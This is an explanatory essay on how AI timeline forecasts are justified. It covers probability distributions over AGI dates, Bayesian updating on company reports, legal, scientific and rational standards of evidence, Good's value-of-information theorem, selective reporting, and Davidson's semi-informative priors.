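# How AI timeline forecasts are justified, and what evidence they may rest on

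## What a timeline forecast claims and how evidence changes it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as doing most of the work that people now do. Forecasters draw on the history of other technologies, theories of what intelligence requires, measured trends in AI abilities, simulations, surveys, betting markets and, lately, reports from inside the companies that develop the most capable systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had moved over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term.

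Timeline forecasts have changed but not converged. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Part of this 23-year gap exists because the two groups answered different questions. The rest is disagreement about the world, which persists among people who have read the same reports.

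### A distribution over dates

A timeline is a probability distribution. It gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year, and leaves some probability that it never arrives. The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. A forecaster with a median of 2040 thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by then, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2040. If her 10th-to-90th percentile range is 2029 to 2075, she sees a 10% chance that the milestone arrives by 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2075 or never. Such ranges usually stretch further after the median than before it, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but has no latest possible date.

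As of February 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave an average 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That leaves a 50% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2033, so reaching 2034 without it would not refute the forecast. A single outcome rarely refutes a distribution this wide, which is one reason so much of the argument over timelines is about how people justify them.

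The most likely single year in a forecast can differ from the median, and readers often confuse the two. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which an AI takeoff happens in 2027. Seven months later, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. These claims are consistent, because a forecaster can give 2027 a probability of 15%, more than any other year, and still put most of her probability after 2030.

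Forecast dates also depend on the conditions attached to them. The panel's median year of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and its unconditional median falls some years later. The 40% is approximate because multiplying a group's medians does not give exactly the median of its members' products. For the 2027 forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

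### Which milestone

Forecasters use "AGI" to mean several different things and have coined other terms for related concepts. The table gives the definitions that matter most here. OpenAI's definition is as reported in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

| Milestone | What has to be true | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI) | A "highly autonomous system" outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Hastings-Woodhouse |
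| AGI (expert panel) | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research Institute |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person; in a stricter version, they outperform people at every task | Sarma and colleagues |
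| Full automation of labour | Machines can take over every occupation | Sarma and colleagues |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Sarma and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues |

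Some of these conditions describe what a system can do in its developer's lab, and others describe what has happened to the economy. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages, in which a capability exists somewhere, firms build it into widely used products, and society measurably changes. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The time between stages is disputed, since American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

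If milestone B cannot happen without milestone A, then B can never be more probable than A by any given date, and its median can come no earlier. Without such a relation, little can be inferred about one median from the other. Even when the rule applies, people do not always follow it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time deployment takes once the capability exists, but their chapter on methods lists the same 69-year gap among the effects of wording a question differently. The second explanation looks better, at least on the stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, because machines that outperform people at every task could already do every job. If so, a good part of the gap comes from inconsistency among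 the respondents, and reporting either date alone would misrepresent what they believe.

The forecasts of 2027 and 2050 do not contradict each other, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to excel at only one kind of work and so might arrive long before the panel's AGI. But Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which is more capable than the panel's AGI, would arrive before 2028. The panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% by that year, times the 80%). Its AGI had to be a commercial product at a bounded cost, which could add a few years. The panel also answered in April and May, half a year before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at a leading developer, and its assessment was the biggest single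 influence on the November forecast. Some panellists would presumably answer differently today, but only a very large shift would close the gap.

### How an observation changes a forecast

Bayes' rule says how far an observation should move a belief. Its simplest form uses odds. Take two hypotheses, that AGI arrives within ten years and that it arrives later or never. A probability of 50% for the first is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Then

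**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds held before the observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if AGI arrives within ten years, divided by the probability of the observation if AGI arrives later.

Suppose outside investigators report that a leading AI company is making progress at twice its earlier rate. Ada and Ben both think such a report had a 30% chance of appearing by now if AGI is within ten years, and a 10% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the report triples each person's odds that AGI is within ten years. Ada's odds go from 1:1 (50%) to 3:1 (75%), and Ben's go from 1:9 (10%) to 3:9 (25%). Although they agree on the observation and what it signifies, the gap between their probabilities grows from 40 to 50 percentage points, and Ada's odds remain nine times Ben's.

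More evidence would eventually bring Ada and Ben together. Four such observations, each independent of the others under either hypothesis, would multiply the odds by 81 and put Ben at 90% and Ada at almost 99%. Clara starts at 50%, like Ada, but thinks the report was equally likely whether AGI is near or far, because a speed-up in AI research may do little for the other abilities that AGI needs. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she would stay at 50% however many similar reports appeared, while Ada moved closer to certainty.

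Tadepalli (2026) took a position like Clara's in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that the METR assessment is evidence about the automation of AI research but not about the next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that dominates experts in everything. People with long timelines mostly doubt that next step, because they think progress outside AI research depends on things like collecting data in other fields. The argument limits the update but doesn't cancel it. Suppose the assessment raises the chance of a superhuman researcher by some date from 20% to 60%. Someone who gives the next step an 80% chance of following in time goes from 16% to 48% for the whole sequence, while someone who gives it 25% goes from 5% to 15%. Both estimates triple, but the second person still has little reason to expect superintelligence soon.

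A likelihood ratio also shrinks when the observation has another explanation. Tadepalli thinks that Anthropic's researchers probably had more computing power for experiments than the earlier trend would have given them, and that this accounts for much of the acceleration. If Ada decides for such reasons that the report had a 20% chance of appearing even with AGI far off, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and her probability ends at 60%. METR cautioned that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Some observations are almost equally likely under either hypothesis. Fast adoption of AI with little visible effect on national productivity would be expected if AI were going to integrate slowly, but also in the early years of a transformation like electrification. Sarma and colleagues conclude that these figures can support either view.

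How far a reader should revise a forecast also depends on how much she expected the news. An observation can multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most one divided by the probability she had given the observation beforehand, so news she thought 50% likely can at most double her confidence. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published model-based distributions, the most aggressive of which gave under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's work, so that work could justify a very large revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was less surprised. He complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and asked what people had expected METR to find. He put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues thought it likely.

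### The outside and the inside view

A forecaster can take a prior of 50% or 10% from the outside view, which means setting aside the details of the case and looking at the record of similar ones, such as how long other ambitious technologies took or how often confident dates have slipped. The inside view means working from the mechanism, for instance by estimating how much computing power a human-level system would need and when developers will have it. Forecasters commonly take a prior from the outside view and adjust it with the inside view, but the order is not fixed, and people differ widely in how much they trust each. Sarma and colleagues regard historical analogies as of limited value for something without precedent. This objection weakens the outside view, but it does not make a detailed model of an unprecedented event any more reliable.

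Their review also finds that colleagues with much the same training, working from the same data, still often disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be, and that agreeing on a definition does not end the disagreement. The review is a synthesis of the literature, drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, and it does not measure how often such disagreements occur. It attributes them to three open questions: whether larger versions of existing systems will be enough for AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve once it matches people. A person's answers to those questions largely determine the likelihood ratios they assign to new results.

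For *AI Timelines* in 2023, Habryka asked three people, each with at least hundreds of hours of work on the subject, when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had a median of four years, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy thirteen, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch forty. Erdil thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that the law shouldn't be applied when extrapolating a trend, since nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to correct for optimism. He has a point, because a measured trend already includes past delays, but it leaves out the delays between reaching a given level of computing power and having a system that can do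 the job. Kokotajlo conceded that he had fallen for the planning fallacy when predicting how quickly companies would turn their models into products.

Erdil partly accepted the inside view. He gave a 50% chance that a model of the kind Cotra and Kokotajlo used, which turns the question into one about computing power, would capture most of what mattered. He said that if he fully believed it, he would roughly share Cotra's forecast. Giving the model half weight is enough to produce his later forecast. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of AI within thirteen years and a 90% chance within forty (the second figure is only for illustration). At half weight, it contributes 45 percentage points by year forty. Suppose Erdil also thinks that, if the model is wrong, AI has a 10% chance of arriving within forty years. That adds another 5 points, so his median is forty years. He and Cotra could agree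 about everything inside the model and still have medians that differ by a factor of three, because he doubted more than she did that any such model was right.

All three did agree that they would move substantially towards shorter timelines if AI became much better at transfer learning, which means applying what it has learned in one domain to another. By November 2026, forecasters were drawing on a different sort of observation, that AI was accelerating AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She had read only the public version of the METR assessment, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

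## Rational, legal and scientific standards of evidence

Readers of the public version of METR's assessment know what the investigators concluded but cannot examine most of what persuaded them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, discussed a similar predicament in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007). In his example, a police commissioner tells a friend in strict confidence that a man called Wulky Wilkinsen runs organised crime in their city. A commissioner is much more likely to say this about a crime boss than about anyone else, so the tip has a high likelihood ratio. The friend should take it seriously and would be foolhardy to insult Wilkinsen.

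No court would imprison Wilkinsen because of the tip, and Yudkowsky thinks the courts are right. If they imprisoned everyone a commissioner named, most of the prisoners might be real crime bosses at first. But commissioners would come to abuse the power, and real bosses would work harder to stay anonymous, so a growing share of the prisoners would be innocent. The tip is informative partly because courts don't imprison people on such tips. A company's confidential account of its own progress could likewise become less informative if governments or investors began to act on such accounts automatically.

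Yudkowsky's other example is his statement that he was wearing white socks at 8:33 p.m. on 18 August 2007. Readers may believe this, and he could testify to it in court, but he does not count it as scientific, because no reader can run an experiment to check it. Scientific knowledge, in his sense, consists of generalisations that anyone can test on new cases without trusting an authority. Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace add in *Rational Evidence* that a reader could testify in court that Yudkowsky had told her his socks were white, but not that they were white, because that would be hearsay.

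Rational evidence, the broadest of these categories, includes any observation whose likelihood ratio differs from 1, whether or not anyone else can check it. The legal test of relevance is similar. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from the legal scholar Richard Lempert. Investigators find type A blood at a crime scene. The accused has type A blood, and so does half the population of possible suspects. The blood was certain to be type A if he is guilty and had a 50% chance of being type A if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the evidence is relevant.

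Courts nevertheless exclude some relevant evidence, such as hearsay and evidence of bad character. Often they exclude a use of the evidence and not the evidence itself. A witness may repeat an absent person's words to prove that he spoke them, though not to prove that they were true. A forecaster could treat a chief executive's announcement that AGI is two years away in the same manner, by accepting it as evidence of what the company tells its investors and setting it aside as evidence of when AGI will come. (Legal evidence is not quite a subset of rational evidence, since courts also admit things like floor plans, which merely help a jury follow the case.)

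Yudkowsky regards the extra requirements for legal and scientific evidence as pragmatic choices. Scientists commonly treat a result as publishable if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, but that threshold is a convention they could lower. He considers rational evidence objective, which is too strong a claim for forecasting, where Ada and Clara could give the same report likelihood ratios of 3 and 1. Still, neither of them could make the report uninformative by declaring it inadmissible.

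### The case for using everything

Rudolf Carnap's 1950 requirement of total evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* presents it, says that a scientist's degree of belief should reflect all the relevant evidence available to her. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (Suppes, 1966) describes the puzzle that the requirement is meant to solve. Jones is between fifty and sixty years old, and also between fifty-five and sixty-five. People in the second range are less likely to live another fifteen years than people in the first, so the two facts imply different probabilities for Jones. Carnap's remedy is to combine the facts, which puts Jones between fifty-five and sixty, and to use the probability for that group.

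Suppes doubted that anyone needed a separate requirement to use all available evidence. Weather forecasters do not list all their evidence, and a person catching a ball could not. His Bayesian treatment assigns the two probabilities for Jones to different states of knowledge, so they do not conflict. This removes the paradox but does not explain why anyone should prefer to act on the fuller state of knowledge.

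Excluding private evidence doesn't always make a forecast more cautious, because partial evidence can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) gives the example of a man who says that his name is Fritz. This is normally a good reason to believe it, but not if we learn that he is a pathological liar. If we then learn that an enemy invented the story about his lying, we again have good reason to believe him. New evidence can also change what we should conclude from measurements of AI. Suppose that a model's public score on a programming test suggests rapid progress, but an unpublished company file shows that its training data contained the answers. A forecaster who admits only public evidence would count the score and ignore the file, and may therefore overestimate progress.

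In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why, if a probability is a relation between a statement and some body of evidence, we should prefer a figure based on a great deal of evidence to an equally correct one based on little. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a proof about a person who maximises expected utility, meaning the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If an observation is free, she never expects to do worse by making it before she acts, and sometimes expects to do better. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later discovered a similar proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) drew attention to another forerunner, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

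Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. A gambler can stake $1 to make a profit of $1, or not bet, and she can listen to a free tip first. Suppose, for example, that she gives Red Rum a 40% chance of winning. Without the tip she doesn't bet, because she would lose 20 cents on average. She thinks the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse's chance is 70% if he forecasts a win and 10% if he forecasts a loss. She will bet only if he forecasts a win, and she then expects to gain 40 cents. She gives that forecast a 50% chance, so listening is worth 20 cents to her in advance. A poorer tipster, whose forecasts could move her only to 45% or 35%, would be worth nothing, because she wouldn't bet either way. But she could never expect to lose money by listening.

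The proof is short. Let P(h, e) be the probability that hypothesis h is true and that the observation turns out to be e, and let u(a, h) be the value of act a if h is true. Someone who doesn't look has to choose one act to cover every possible observation, so the most she can expect is

maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h)

Someone who looks can choose the best act separately for each observation, and expects

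Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h)

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because a person who looks can still choose the same act whatever she sees.

The theorem is about gathering new evidence, whereas Carnap wanted people to use the evidence they already had. Good answered that consulting one's own records is also an observation, and takes almost no effort. By this argument, a forecaster who has seen a confidential figure has nothing to gain by ignoring it in her own decisions, even if she cannot cite it to others.

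### What the theorem assumes

Gathering the evidence must take no time, effort or money, which rules out reading everything. Observing it must also not change the events the outcome depends on. A government that demanded companies' internal progress figures could break this condition if the companies responded by changing what they built.

Ahmed and Salow also describe a stranger exception. An unmarked clock has one hand with sixty possible positions, and an observer can tell where it points only to within one position on either side. When the hand points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so she pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, and loses. When the hand points to an even number, she bets on odd and loses again, so she would do better not to look. The example relies on the disputed view that people can have evidence without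 knowing exactly what it is, and it is hard to say how often forecasters are in that position. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes further and calls Good's general conclusion clearly false.

Ordinary errors of judgement matter more for forecasting. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work showing that free information can leave people worse off if they take signals at face value, forget things or think wishfully. Suppose a bookmaker pays the tipster to forecast a win whatever the tipster thinks. A gambler who doesn't know this raises her probability of a win to 70% and bets. The horse's chance is still 40%, so she loses 20 cents on average, when she could have lost nothing by refusing to listen. If she had known about the payment, she would have given the tip a likelihood ratio of 1 and ignored it.

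Good proved only that looking at evidence is worthwhile by the person's own estimate of how it reached her, so dishonest sources don't refute his theorem. A gambler who trusts a corrupt tipster can expect to gain from his tips and still lose. Anyone who appeals to total evidence to defend a forecast based on company sources also has to defend an estimate of how those sources decide what to reveal.

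### The case for leaving some out

People can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose an AI company runs ten tests of its new model and publishes only the best result. Each test has a 30% chance of an impressive result if AGI is less than ten years away and a 10% chance if it is not, and the tests are independent under either hypothesis. An impressive result on one test, chosen in advance, would have a likelihood ratio of 3. But the chance of at least one impressive result in ten is 97% if AGI is near and 65% if it is not, so the likelihood ratio of the published result is only about 1.5. With thirty tests, it would be 1.04. Ben, who started at 10%, should raise his probability that AGI is near to 14% if the company ran ten tests, and hardly at all if it ran thirty. If he treats the published result as if it came from a single test chosen in advance, he will raise it to 25%.

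A reader who knew how many tests the company had run could make the correction herself. Usually she doesn't know, but she can use an admission rule instead. If she counts only tests that the company announced beforehand, the likelihood ratio for each impressive result returns to 3. This rule excludes the other published successes, but they were weak evidence anyway.

Investors have long had a similar problem. Accounting rules restrict how a company may present its results, and shareholders can sue if the figures mislead them, but they have no such protection against general praise. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, admirers repeatedly called it the most innovative business in America. Many were probably sincere, but their praise drew attention away from the risks Enron was taking. Someone who ignored the praise and read the financial statements would have lost very little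 information.

Readers are biased too, and their biases are harder to correct because people seldom notice their own. Lawyers have argued for two centuries about whether to exclude evidence that might mislead the people judging it. Jeremy Bentham opposed excluding relevant evidence unless it was superfluous or would cause disproportionate delay, expense or trouble, since any relevant item might help a court reach the truth. Frederick Schauer, a modern defender of exclusion, answers that judges who assess hearsay case by case may make more mistakes than judges who reject all of it, even though a blanket rule sometimes discards good evidence. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legal evidence, there is no strong empirical basis for believing that exclusionary rules reduce mistakes. Anyone who claims that forecasters would be more accurate if they ignored insiders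 would likewise have to prove it, which would require comparing the records of forecasters who ignored insiders with the records of those who didn't.

This kind of rule is also hard to follow alone. A judge sitting without a jury has to hear disputed evidence to decide whether to exclude it, and cannot then forget it. A forecaster reading about AI has much the same problem. She can still estimate what the public evidence alone would support and publish that figure beside her own, so that readers can see how much of her forecast they have to take on trust.

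A better argument for exclusion is that it encourages people to produce stronger evidence, which holds even if everyone judges weak evidence well. If courts refuse second-hand testimony, lawyers have to find the first-hand witness. Likewise, if governments gave no weight to company results that outsiders had not checked, companies that wanted credit for their results would have a reason to let outsiders check them. This supports a rule about what officials should credit in public, but it gives nobody a reason to disbelieve a result in private. An official who privately dismissed results because of the rule could be badly unprepared.

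Some rules exclude evidence for reasons other than accuracy. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* defends Carnap's principle with Good's proof, then considers the principle's apparent conflict with anti-discrimination rules, which restrict the use of information such as an applicant's sex. Yudkowsky's reason for keeping science public is also partly social. He wants a "protected pool of beliefs" that are especially reliable, so that people can build on a result without first deciding whether they trust the person who found it. This is valuable in a field where many readers distrust the companies and many others distrust the companies' critics. But knowledge enters the pool more slowly, because other people must first have had the chance to check it.

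### Evidence that cannot be shared

Scientists have asked for public evidence since the seventeenth century, when Robert Boyle, a founder of the Royal Society, insisted that people should witness experiments together. In 1952 the philosopher Carl Hempel required that different observers be able to obtain the evidence for a scientific statement, and that the evidence not depend essentially on the observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on evidence contrasts this kind of evidence with the evidence a person has for her own headache. She has good reason to believe that she has one, but nobody else can have the experience that justifies her belief.

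Outsiders could examine an AI company's internal records if the company agreed, so the records, unlike a headache, are the kind of evidence Hempel had in mind. But outsiders cannot use them until they have access. The best-known philosophical attack on the requirement that scientific evidence be public concerns evidence like the headache. In *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* (1997), Goldman pointed out that researchers who study the mind rely on people's reports of their own experiences, which no second investigator can inspect. He concluded that scientists should drop the publicity requirement, and he also rejected the weaker demand that somebody publicly validate a method's reliability. *Scientific Methods Must Be Public* replies that non-public methods are scientifically illegitimate, and that a leading technique for sampling people's inner experience is public after all. Even if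 Goldman is right, his argument does little for a company that wants its unpublished measurements to count as science, because the company, unlike his subjects, could make its evidence public and has chosen not to.

Forecasters' hunches about where the technology is going may be evidence that they cannot communicate to others. Van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, asks whether such evidence can justify a belief. He believes free will is incompatible with determinism. David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired, rejected this view while understanding every argument van Inwagen could give for it. Van Inwagen remained confident, and his best guess was that he had some insight he could not communicate to Lewis.

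He objected that critics of religion apply W. K. Clifford's principle, that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, to religious belief and almost nothing else. He argued that if evidence means what a person could produce in a courtroom or a laboratory, it doesn't adequately support most political and philosophical beliefs either. If it did, well-informed people would agree about them far more than they do. But if evidence includes insight that people can't communicate, the critics can't be sure that religious believers lack it.

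The same difficulty arises for Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, who still disagreed in 2023 after hearing one another's arguments. Each could claim an insight that the others lacked, and a reader could not tell from the claims alone whose was genuine. Forecasters can, however, move part of the way towards one another, which is less natural for someone defending a thesis about free will. Unexplained hunches can also build up a public record. If a forecaster's hunches have come true more often than other people's, outsiders have a reason to listen to the next one, even though they don't have whatever evidence she is responding to. For AGI, that record has to come from forecasts on other questions.

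Public evidence wouldn't necessarily end the disagreement. Van Inwagen cites two leading experts on the Neanderthals who drew seemingly convincing but completely different accounts of human evolution from the same fossil record. But making the evidence public lets other people see which inferences the experts disagree about.

### Whether a timeline can be scientific

Under Yudkowsky's definition of science, the statement in August 2007 that the Sun would rise on 18 September was not a scientific belief, which he admits may seem perverse. The statement was an extrapolation from models of the solar system, which were scientific because anyone could test them. He distinguishes the prediction from the models because even an accepted theory can fail in a new case, and running an experiment would be pointless if its result already counted as scientific knowledge. His definition also excludes historical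 knowledge. People have good reason to believe that Alexander the Great existed, but they depend on writers such as Plutarch and cannot repeat the events.

A commenter asked whether this would exclude papers about a single supernova. Yudkowsky replied that such data are scientific evidence, because astronomers use them to generalise about supernovae, but that a particular telescope's sighting of a particular explosion is a historical fact.

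On any one definition, AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so no timeline is a scientific statement by Yudkowsky's standard. A forecast of AGI by 2030 is unscientific in this sense, as its critics say, but so are a forecast of no AGI before 2050 and a refusal to expect AGI at all. The standard therefore gives no reason to prefer one date to another.

The definition is also stricter than ordinary usage, and Yudkowsky himself thinks that a definition of science can't be true or false. Most people would call the sunrise forecast scientific because it follows from well-tested generalisations with almost nothing left to judgement. A timeline does not meet that looser standard either. For example, a forecaster might extrapolate the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Other people can repeat her measurements if the tasks are public and the models remain available,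 and they can examine how long comparable trends have lasted. But nobody has watched AI systems reach some length of task and then seen AGI follow, so the last step, from the trend to AGI, rests on her judgement.

A forecaster can at least keep her probability that a trend leads to AGI separate from the trend itself. The trend implies particular results for next year's models, which other people can measure. If she states the probability as its own number, a reader who disagrees with it can replace it and keep the data. Erdil did something similar when he gave Cotra's kind of model half weight.

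## Base rates and the choice of a prior

In the earlier example, Ada began with a 50% chance that AGI was less than ten years away and Ben began with 10%, and neither gave a reason. One way to justify a starting probability is to ask what a sensible person would believe if she knew almost nothing about AI. Davidson (2021) worked this out in detail for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagines a forecaster who goes into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth launched AI as a field. Each year she learns how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

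She also knows the history of other technologies, but not what any AI system can do. This strict limit on her evidence excludes test results and expert opinion as well as company secrets.

### The rule of succession

The forecaster can't just count past successes, because zero successes in 70 years would give a probability of zero. The same reasoning would have ruled out every invention before it appeared. Pierre-Simon Laplace faced this difficulty when he asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

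Laplace assumed that each trial has the same unknown probability of success, p, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. For AGI, let each year be a trial. A run of n failures has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long run makes small values of p more credible. Averaging p over the updated distribution gives the chance of success in the next year:

∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

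After 70 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2026, the rule of succession gives it a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in 2027 and about a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

Applied to 1956, when there had been no failures yet, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. These figures are too high, because ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance for the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

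### A more sceptical start

Davidson's remedy is to begin with a distribution that favours small values of p. If the initial weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ᵏ⁻², the same calculation gives

**chance of success on the next trial = 1/(k + n)**

The chance of success on the first trial is therefore 1/k. Laplace's rule is the case k = 2, and a larger k has the same effect as k − 2 extra failures before the count began. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is 1 minus the product of the chances of failure on each trial, which simplifies to m/(k + n + m − 1).

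Davidson's preferred value of k is 300. After 70 years without AGI, this gives a chance of 10/379, or about 2.6%, that it arrives in the next ten years. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because the choice of k is based on history and common sense but not on how AI works.

The formula implies that past failures only slightly lower a forecast that was already low. This weakens the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried to build it for seventy years and failed. Davidson compares two travellers who each see ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. The first thought rain had a 1 in 2 chance on any day, and she lowers this to 1 in 12. The second began at 1 in 50 and moves only to 1 in 60. A forecaster with k = 300 is like the second traveller, since seventy failures lower her chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. The failures alone can't justify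 giving AGI a 1% chance in the next ten years. That forecast requires a k of about 920, which means that in 1956 the forecaster would have seen an even chance of AGI taking more than nine centuries.

The failures count against optimists. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had put equal weight on first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weights would have been about 7%, 36% and 56%, because 64 failures in a row are much less likely if the first-year chance was 1/10 than if it was either of the others.

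Davidson also varies how firmly the forecaster holds her first estimate, using a quantity v that he calls the number of virtual successes. The chance on the next trial becomes 1/(k + n/v), which matches the formula above when v = 1. With v = 0.1, fifty failures would cut a chance of 1/100 to 1/600, which he finds much too large a drop. With v = 10, a hundred failures would cut it only to 1/110, which he finds too small. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. When k is 300, the choice of v within that range makes a difference of less than one percentage point.

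### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so a calendar year is a poor measure of research effort. Davidson's second kind of trial is instead a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Defining a trial as a percentage increase makes sense for a forecaster who doesn't know how much work AGI needs, even to within a factor of ten. This definition also follows from a standard economic model of research, if each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI.

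To keep the earlier value of k, Davidson assumes that it describes a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. He puts the growth of AI research at about 11%, based on counts of published papers. At that rate, each year contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year in an ordinary field. The past 70 years then count as 175 ordinary years and the next ten as 25, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is

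25/(300 + 175 + 25 − 1) ≈ 5.0%

The chance almost doubles because faster growth multiplies both the past failures and the future opportunities by 2.5 but leaves the initial 300 unchanged. As long as the rate is steady, the chance stays below 10/80, or 12.5%, however fast the field grows. It can go higher only if effort grows faster in the next ten years than it did in the past.

Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power that anyone has used to develop an AI system. To set the chance that the first trial succeeds, he needs to convert increases in computing power into equivalent increases in research. He cites an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings, while the total research effort roughly doubled. So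 he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. An ordinary field takes about 16.5 years to double its total effort, so a tenfold increase in computing power is equivalent to about 11 years of research in an ordinary field.

By Davidson's figures, it took almost 18 tenfold increases in computation to get from what a dollar could buy in 1956 to what the largest AI system of 2020 used. If, for illustration, there have been three more since then and five more follow by 2036, the past counts as 231 ordinary years and the next ten years as 55, which gives a chance of 55/585, or 9.4%. If only three more follow, which is the average per decade since 1956, the chance is 5.9%. Much of the rise therefore depends on a forecast of how much companies will spend.

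### Davidson's estimates

The table gives Davidson's chances of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020. The last column combines a high first-trial chance with a count that starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
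| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central figure for computing power is high, at 15%, partly because Davidson gave half the weight to late starting dates and partly because he used estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution. For his overall estimate, he gave equal initial weight to the three kinds of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100. For the same distribution, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the 10% point at about 2044 and the median after 2100.

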